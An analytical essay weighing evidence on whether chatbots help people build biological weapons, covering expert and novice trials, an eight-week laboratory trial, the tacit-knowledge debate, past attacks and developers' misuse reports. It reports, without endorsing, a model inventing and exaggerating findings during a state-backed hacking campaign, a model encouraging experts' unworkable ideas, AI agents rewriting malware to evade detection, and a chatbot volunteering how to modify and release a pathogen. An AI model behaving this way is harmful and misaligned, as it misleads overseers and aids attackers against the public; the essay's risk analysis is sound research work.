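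Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the participants' written comments, and 89.6% of participants left comments that showed no sign of difficulty getting dangerous information despite the chatbots' safeguards. This figure, the study's most quoted after the 4.16, is cited as the share who had little difficulty, but many participants may simply not have mentioned it, because the suggested topics for comments did not include safeguards. The labels also recorded a refusal for 24.7% of the people using chatbots and 22.1% of the people working without them, who had nothing to refuse them, so the labelling was hardly reliable. Measuring how strong refusals are requires tests that try to break them.

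### Trials with experts

An expert is more likely than a novice to turn good advice into something that works, so chatbots' effect on trained biologists may matter more. Anthropic has tested this with people with doctorates and describes the trials in its system cards, which developers publish with a model to explain how they tested it. Experts with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reportedly scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, the reported scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it.

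The ratio between the second pair of scores is about 1.7, lower than for the older model. Mythos did not necessarily help less, since the control groups and perhaps the tasks were different. In absolute terms, scores were 27 percentage points higher with Mythos. Two years earlier, OpenAI's experts had gained 0.88 points out of 10 with GPT-4, or about 9 out of 100. The tasks were not the same, but the change is large. Anthropic's experts also worked much faster with the models, whereas OpenAI's had saved no time.

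Anthropic did find better marks on paper. But every virology protocol in its trials contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic also asked biologists to use Mythos to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent, and its evaluators found flaws in even the best plans. One evaluator said Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". When an expert proposed an idea that could not work, Mythos often encouraged it and added detail instead of advising the expert to try something else.

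### What the expert testers saw

Some of the most alarming evidence comes from specialists who test chatbots for AI companies. In April 2026 SFist, a San Francisco news site, relayed what several of them had told the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, said that a chatbot had described how an attacker might modify a pathogen and where to release it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company behind the chatbot added safeguards after his test, but he thought them inadequate. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who co-wrote both of the 2023 chatbot studies that lacked a search-engine control, said that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world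 harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

Relman's account deserves weight because he can judge whether an answer is scientifically sound, which most people who test chatbots cannot. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that most skilled red-teamers lack expertise in biological risk, and that most biologists have no experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. But an expert's knowledge also shapes the conversation, because he knows how to phrase a question, which answers to pursue and which to discard. What shocked Relman might have meant little to a beginner, and nobody with his expertise worked on the same problem with a search engine for comparison.

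The companies' reply has the same gap. Each fact in an answer may be public even though the selection and order of those facts are not. Zhang's novices could use the public internet and scored about 5%. Relman's remark is still worth testing, because a search engine mostly answers what people ask, and beginners often don't know what to ask. Researchers could give the same goal to people with and without a chatbot and count the important considerations each group missed. His testimony is good evidence that a chatbot can produce such an answer, but we can't infer much from it about how much the chatbot adds until someone runs that comparison.

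### Why better answers are not yet a weapon

A 2024 trial with 100 people found no significant benefit, but a 2026 trial with 57 found a large one. RAND's first study had concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models, but in 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide a motivated user. Differences between the tests may explain part of this change. RAND's teams had to write a complete plan, while Zhang's novices mostly answered questions with fixed answers, a format that suits language models. Rerunning the 2024 trials with newer models would show how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

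None of these trials measured whether anyone could carry out what they had written. RAND graded plans and left out the laboratory work, which its researchers expected to be even harder. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert test results into an estimate of the risk of attack, but one of its calculations starts by assuming that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a complex virus by 10 percentage points, a figure that exam scores don't provide. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory, published the same month as Zhang's, and found that chatbots gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks.

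Scores on written tests also understate the effect of errors. A protocol that is right in nine steps out of ten may earn 90% of the marks and still produce nothing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Zhang's results support her. When novices with chatbots said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without chatbots. The chatbots improved their judgement somewhat, but not enough to make it reliable. But written tests can also exaggerate the effect of errors, because they grade a plan only once, while someone in a laboratory can see that an experiment has failed, ask the chatbot why, and try again.

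OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own products. Gryphon Scientific both wrote the tasks for OpenAI's trial and graded the answers, and SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, employs several of the researchers who worked with Zhang. These ties do not show that the results are wrong, but outsiders have little means of checking them. OpenAI had a sound reason for keeping its tasks and marking schemes private, since publishing them could help an attacker, but other scientists therefore cannot judge whether an answer that earned 8 out of 10 was dangerous.

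## Does better information bring a novice closer to a working weapon?

A correct answer on a written test helps an attacker only if he can put it into practice. Many scholars of biological weapons doubt that a novice could, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. If they are right, a chatbot can teach a novice a lot without making him much more dangerous. Others reply that most of what matters can be written down, and that chatbots already explain it well. Since February 2026, the two sides have also debated a large laboratory trial.

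### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that knowledge of biological weapons does not pass easily from one person to another, contrary to common belief. She found that in past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success, which also depended on intangible factors such as how a programme organised and managed its work. She saw the same constraints in smaller programmes, and thought that secrecy made them worse by keeping people from sharing what they know.

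For a later book with the same main title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely give their sponsors the results they expect, however much they spend. This is partly because living organisms react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, which makes them unpredictable.

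In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), the physician Amesh Adalja credited the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying a weapon-maker's need for tacit knowledge. He wrote that he had often lectured on the "standard narrative", in which simpler techniques and easily found microbes make biological weapons a growing threat, but that he added Vogel's point as a caveat.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied her argument to AI. She argues that new tools do not remove the barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. That is a reasonable lesson from earlier technologies, but unlike with those, a user can ask a chatbot what went wrong.

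Her argument is about how organisations are managed as much as it is about hands-on skill. A novice working alone avoids the problems of a badly managed programme, but he also has no colleagues to learn from.

### Can words replace practice?

The term "tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of skill, and some are much easier to pass on than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a group that works together. A chatbot could plausibly supply the first, but it cannot supply muscle memory.

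Jia and her co-authors, who work at SecureBio, also estimate how long a newcomer takes to learn each skill.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a long protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
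| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These figures come from the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not from an experiment. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience protects the public less than many people assume. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, the kind of support that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says secret programmes lack. The claim about the simplest route matters more than these numbers, but outsiders can't easily check it because a convincing demonstration would amount to instructions.

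Brent and McKelvey go further and argue that safety assessments begin with a mistaken assumption that weapons development requires tacit knowledge at all. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also listed "elements of success", from acquiring materials to performing technical procedures, that a language model can describe in words. Using this list, they judged that three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

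The bomber shows that a determined person can get demanding laboratory work right, but his one success does not show how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals, which behave more predictably than living cells. Brent and McKelvey assessed the instructions the models wrote, but no novice carried them out. Their finding therefore only partly answers the tacit-knowledge argument, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never denied that people could describe the steps.

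Another reply is that attackers may come to need less hands-on skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of exam questions about dangerous knowledge, defends testing knowledge partly on the grounds that automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories may weaken the practical obstacles. It also argues that some knowledge helps a person overcome obstacles to getting equipment and materials. The first argument is a forecast, and outsourcing has a drawback for attackers, who have to let somebody else see part of the work.

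### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers can test this by giving novices a laboratory and seeing what they manage. In 2025 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran a pilot with ten employees who had no wet-lab experience. Over three days, everyone tried to get bacteria to take up supplied DNA and use it. Some had only the internet, while others also had o1, an OpenAI model. The pilot showed that such an experiment was feasible, but ten people are too few to settle much. Even if four out of five had succeeded with the model and one out of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten.

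Active Site ran a trial fifteen times as large, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 153 people recruited around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates and half were studying a biological science, so the "novices" were usually inexperienced science students rather than complete outsiders.

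The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They offered each person 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and got two newer models as they came out that summer. The researchers blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries for the second group. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using chatbots before learning their group.

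Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock list that included irrelevant materials, and as many attempts as they liked, but no protocols and no teaching except in safety. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

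| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with chatbots and five without them completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had registered this comparison as their main measure before the trial began, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

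### What the main result rules out

The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them (the risk ratio), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet-only group's success rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with chatbots of between just under 2% and about 17%. A trial of this size could have produced this result if chatbots cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or if they more than doubled it, but a fivefold or tenfold increase does not fit the data.

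The interval is wide because few people completed the sequence. If four more people with chatbots had done so, the ratio would have doubled to 1.58. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if chatbots doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them.

A rough calculation from the trial's published counts puts the true effect of chatbots between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. One version of GovAI's estimate of the risk of attack assumed a gain of 10 points for science graduates making a complex virus. The trial does not refute that assumption, which may concern better models and more capable people. But the trial's novices, working on a simpler virus with a free laboratory and chatbots without classifiers, probably gained less than 10 points.

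The firmest finding is that 73 of the 77 people in the chatbot group did not complete the core sequence. In the summer of 2025, leading models did not enable ordinary students to do this work reliably within eight weeks.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Among people with chatbots, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with chatbots and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Both p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers tested only whether chatbots helped, not whether they hurt, and didn't correct for testing several tasks.

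Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into smaller steps. The chatbot group did better at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of the DNA task. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four. The researchers' statistical model, which accounts for the order of the steps, puts the probability that chatbots helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

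After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one model. They assumed that chatbots have a similar, though not identical, effect on each task, so the tasks where many people succeeded help to estimate the effect on the others. They estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%. This is probably the best single estimate of uplift from the trial, but the researchers chose the calculation after the trial, and it depends on the assumption that how much chatbots help with growing cells is evidence of how much they help with making a virus.

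The results also suggest, though from small numbers, that steps in a real laboratory are not independent, contrary to the assumption in Olvera's seven-step calculation. Nine of the 153 participants managed both to assemble DNA and to produce a virus, while the separate success rates for the two tasks predict about four if they were unrelated.

### A result that few expected

Before the results were known, a separate team surveyed subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), who forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the chatbot group would finish the core sequence. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the outcome had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

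The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a chatbot. They also expected chatbots to multiply the success rate by 2.25, a figure inside the trial's confidence interval. So the trial clearly shows that the work was harder than they thought, but it is much weaker evidence that chatbots help less than they thought.

The researchers had been even more optimistic. To decide how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% would finish without chatbots and 40.4% with them. They expected chatbots to help most with the DNA task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. But fewer than one in five people in either group finished that task, and chatbots gave no advantage.

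Hong and colleagues expected chatbots to make little difference to growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet this was the core task that most people completed, and the one where chatbots seemed to help most. The researchers write that success was much higher than anticipated even without chatbots, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial and observed 55%. More than half of the internet-only group learned, without a teacher, a skill that scholars would call tacit.

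Videos may explain some of that. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with chatbots rated it above any single model. Over the eight weeks, the internet-only group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them, while the group with chatbots became less convinced that chatbots were helping.

### Wrong advice

If the chatbots failed at the task that looked best suited to them, their advice may have been the cause, rather than the participants' manual skill. The DNA task began with a puzzle that people could solve entirely on a computer, by choosing the right pieces from a supplied set. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

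For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people in that group, 60 had requested materials for the DNA task, and Active Site had counted 56 of those people as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 produced the correct DNA, so it looked as if most people had chosen the right materials and then failed at the lab work.

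But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in the last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. On this count, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

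This weakens the reading of the trial as support for the tacit-knowledge argument. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the chatbot group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. The estimate is generous, because the 29 who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest and might have done better at the bench whatever the chatbots told them. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

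Bad advice also cannot fully explain the low success rate, because most of the internet-only group failed the same task without a chatbot. But the notebooks do explain why the models gave so little advantage over a search engine at a step where a better model should give a large one.

How people used the chatbots may also have mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. About 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which gives little support to the idea that more use would have helped.

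### Better models and the same hands

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and infer that a new trial could show greater uplift. The inference is sensible for the DNA puzzle, because developers can train a model to stop giving a wrong answer or connect it to software that analyses DNA. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have reduced such errors since their trial.

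The newest models still do poorly on harder versions of the same work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the time on the part that asks for a full protocol. When it failed, the plan was more often nearly right but contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. Missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause. This is compatible with Active Site's finding because Active Site had deliberately simplified its DNA task.

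The same model solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks when given ten attempts at each. That would help an expert, who can read ten plans and pick the sound one. A novice may have to test the plans in the laboratory, which takes time and uses up materials.

Further training of the model won't improve a novice's manual skill. But the cell-growing results show that people can acquire this skill by practising, and a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. Olvera is more pessimistic about the attacker's chances. She points out that the virus in the same trial was simpler to make than influenza, and that the work was only a small part of what a weapon requires.

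Producing the virus was harder than growing cells. Participants could attempt it only after they had learned to keep cells alive, and most who got that far still failed. Going by the published percentages, 14 of 53 succeeded with chatbots and 9 of 42 without them. Those counts use a pass mark that the researchers lowered before they knew who was in which group. Nobody has shown how much of the failure came from poor technique, bad advice or lack of time.

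For that reason, the trial cannot show exactly how much of the barrier is information that a better model could supply and how much is skill that it could not. Participants did not have to find a building, buy equipment, obtain materials, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, which made the work easier than an attacker's would be. However, they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Because everyone worked alone, the trial hardly tested Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisations, although Vogel sat on its advisory board.

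### The trials that nobody has run

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or a large randomised trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a chatbot. The best evidence on practical uplift therefore comes from inexperienced students using models that are now more than a year old.

The first of Righetti's five lessons from the trial explains part of this delay. A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a careful trial takes months. Four leading models came out while this one was running. Righetti proposes separate trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

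His second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But four people had to work on it full-time for more than a year. The cost is small for an AI company, which makes the lack of a second trial harder to excuse.

He also warns that trials measure what a model can do combined with how well people use it, and that nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop. This is prudent, but it means a company will sometimes restrict its models before anyone has shown that they are dangerous. Active Site's funding came partly from the Frontier Model Forum,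 whose member companies have a stake in the answer. The forum had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

The most important trials, those with experts, will be harder to run. Experts may benefit from a new model well before novices do, so a weak result among students offers little reassurance about experts, although there are far more novices. Experts differ so much that two small groups would rarely be comparable. Researchers could get round this by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with a chatbot and one without, and comparing that person's two results.

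## What do past attacks and recorded misuse show?

Laboratory trials measure how well people do when asked to try, so they can't show how many people would set out to build a biological weapon or how such projects usually end. Sceptics answer both questions from history. Olvera's essay *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals, lists only one fatal biological attack by terrorists since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The other incidents it lists, including an attempt to sway a local election with salmonella and two attempts to send ricin by post, killed nobody. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if these weapons were simple to develop.

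### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and wanted to kill many people. GovAI estimates that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, compared with $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. The cult tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, failed, and turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the cult had planned a more effective way of spreading the sarin, which could have killed hundreds, but ended up letting the liquid leak onto the floors of train carriages. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult hadn't worked out where or how to release it.

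Sceptics cite Aum as evidence that even a rich and determined group can fail at a biological attack. But the cult lacked practical biological skill and a good attack plan, and people who worry about AI expect chatbots to help with both. The case shows how high the barrier was in the 1990s, though it doesn't show whether a chatbot would have lowered it.

If the FBI was right to suspect Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters came from someone with far more skill. Ivins was a biodefence researcher who worked with anthrax, and he died before any trial. The letters killed five people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the attack could not grow into an epidemic. Nobody knows whether the sender wanted to kill more people, so the low death toll is weak evidence of how many a skilled attacker could kill.

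### Why practitioners think attacks are rare

The two main reasons Olvera's interviewees gave were that biological weapons are hard to make and that they work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and cannot vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable for almost any practical goal.

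Olvera argues from this that even with AI's help, someone choosing a weapon would still have little reason to choose a virus, because better planning and logistics also make bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. The laboratory trials do not address this argument. It is persuasive for attackers with a political aim or a particular enemy, but less so for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, since no bomb that an individual could build would kill as many as a pandemic. AI could also change which weapon attackers prefer if it helped most with the hardest one, since bombers need less help to begin with.

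Experts disagree about how many people could already misuse viral genomes. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to do it. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a biologist, estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory step is, and whether anyone would notice a person working in the laboratory at night. If Sharkey is right, thousands of capable people choose not to attack, which suggests that attacks are rare largely because few of those people have a motive. If Montague is right, almost nobody can do it, and a technology that gave many more people the ability would create a situation with little precedent.

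### Motive and ability

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his warning on that last possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the same person rarely has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill, but lacks the skill and patience. Amodei fears that AI could guide such a person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. If so, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence that future attacks will be rare, because it depended on a barrier that AI would remove.

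A rate of attacks measured while a barrier was in place does not predict the rate after the barrier is gone, so the argument is sound on that point. But it also depends on two other claims, that AI does remove the barrier and that some of the people it makes capable of an attack would carry one out.

Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The results of Active Site's trial, which used models from that summer, are consistent with a doubling or with no benefit, but not with a tripling.

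Sceptics usually respond to the second point as Transformer does, by noting that attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". Amodei would agree, since his argument starts from the claim that people with the skills seldom want to kill. The number of peaceful biologists is weak evidence of what violent people would do with the same skills.

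A stronger reply is that most people who have the motive and could get the means still would not use them. Amodei calls this the best objection and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A virus may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work could also take months, and most disturbed individuals lack that much patience. GovAI's figures support him on patience. It estimates that among lone attackers who put a month into such a project, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. The experts and superforecasters in the survey it drew on put the share lasting a year lower, at about 5%.

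Amodei still thinks this is weak protection. Motives change, and committed terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers spend long periods preparing. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as many people can carry one out, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. He adds that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true of any catastrophe, however unlikely, so deciding how much precaution is worthwhile requires an estimate of how rare the motive is.

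In its model of lone attackers, GovAI assumes that in a given year about 0.3 in every million people with a laboratory-biology doctorate would try to make a virus as a weapon. The rate is 0.03 per million for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else. GovAI therefore assumes that the most skilled people are the most likely to try, the reverse of what Amodei suggests. But his conclusion still holds, because the less skilled groups are so much larger. GovAI counts roughly 150,000 people with such doctorates and enough money for the equipment, compared with 20 million graduates and 200 million others.

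GovAI modelled a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus and also helps with planning. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. About nine-tenths of the added risk comes from people without a doctorate. The model also assumes that such people become twice as likely to try. A rough recalculation from the published figures without that assumption lowers the 1.0% by about 40%. GovAI's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its estimate of the risk.

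### Four quiet years

No AI-enabled biological attack had happened by early 2026, according to Transformer. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen on its own. This claim is narrower because it does not cover people using AI. Amodei says attackers have already used language models, but not for biology.

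Sceptics can reasonably ask how long the warnings can go unfulfilled before people stop believing them. The answer depends on how frequent the attacks were supposed to be. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is

*e*^(−*rn*)

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* years without an attack, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). If we count the time since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 as four years without an attack, that record excludes only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months.

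The serious estimates are far lower than that. If GovAI's rate of 1.0% a year already applied, there would still be a 96% chance of four years without an attack. At its baseline of 0.15%, the chance would be 99.4%. The lack of an attack so far therefore gives almost no help in choosing between the two rates, and ruling out the 1% rate by waiting would take about 300 years without an attack.

Even the 0.75 figure assumes that the danger was constant over the four years. If models became useful to attackers only in mid-2025, little more than one year without an attack counts, and the upper bound rises to between two and three attacks a year. By the same arithmetic, forty years without a terrorist epidemic rule out only rates above 7.5% a year, so both GovAI's baseline and a risk fifty times as high remain possible.

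Arrests would be better evidence than epidemics, because failed plots should be more common than successful ones and leave equipment and chat logs behind. A growing number of amateurs caught with makeshift laboratories would support the warnings long before anyone succeeded. If the number stayed flat while models kept improving, that would count against the warnings.

### What developers have caught

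AI companies can see what some attackers ask their models to do, which is evidence that historians of terrorism lack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

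Security researchers complained that they could not check this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as malicious web addresses and file signatures, that defenders use to look for the same attacker on their own networks. Without these details, outsiders had to take the company's word for both the attack and how much of it Claude had carried out.

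Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists malware names and other indicators for several cases. One case is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the operation's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. Anthropic links part of the operation to a July 2026 report by Microsoft on the same method of stealing data through hotel wifi. Microsoft's report helps corroborate the attack, but only Anthropic could see what Claude contributed.

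In another group of cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and demanded money not to publish it. One affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The thefts did real damage, but ShinyHunters was already known for large-scale data theft, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals hunted for such weaknesses before AI. The company describes AI's uplift as greater speed, scale and depth, but gives no comparison group to show how many of these thefts would have succeeded anyway. AI probably made them faster and let fewer people do more, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

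Other developers had earlier reported more modest effects. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that malicious users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Google's threat-intelligence group had reached a similar conclusion about Gemini that January, but in November it described malicious programs that query a language model while they run, including one that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already reported that program in July, so the evidence did not come only from an AI company. This evidence confirms that hackers used AI in a real operation, but it doesn't show that they needed it.

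The number of cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure depends on how many people misused Claude, how hard the company looked for them and what it considered grounds for a ban, and it does not measure harm.

### Rockets and pathogens

The September report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In the most advanced, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use. In the four cases of weapons development, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and Claude took the place of software engineers. These users clearly intended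 military use, but Claude helped capable groups work faster rather than helping novices.

The five biology cases drew the most attention, but they have the weakest evidence of harmful intent. In one, a classifier blocked a grant application for research at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the models gave mainly clerical help. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two involved toxins that could have medical uses.

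Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly to protect them. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its restrictions to do work with dangerous potential, but not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

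The Washington Examiner wrote in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which the report does not assert. Volz correctly reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The National (2026) quoted an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the biology cases because, although Anthropic had a decent reason for withholding the details, nobody else can judge whether this was preparation for a weapon, vaccine research or something in between.

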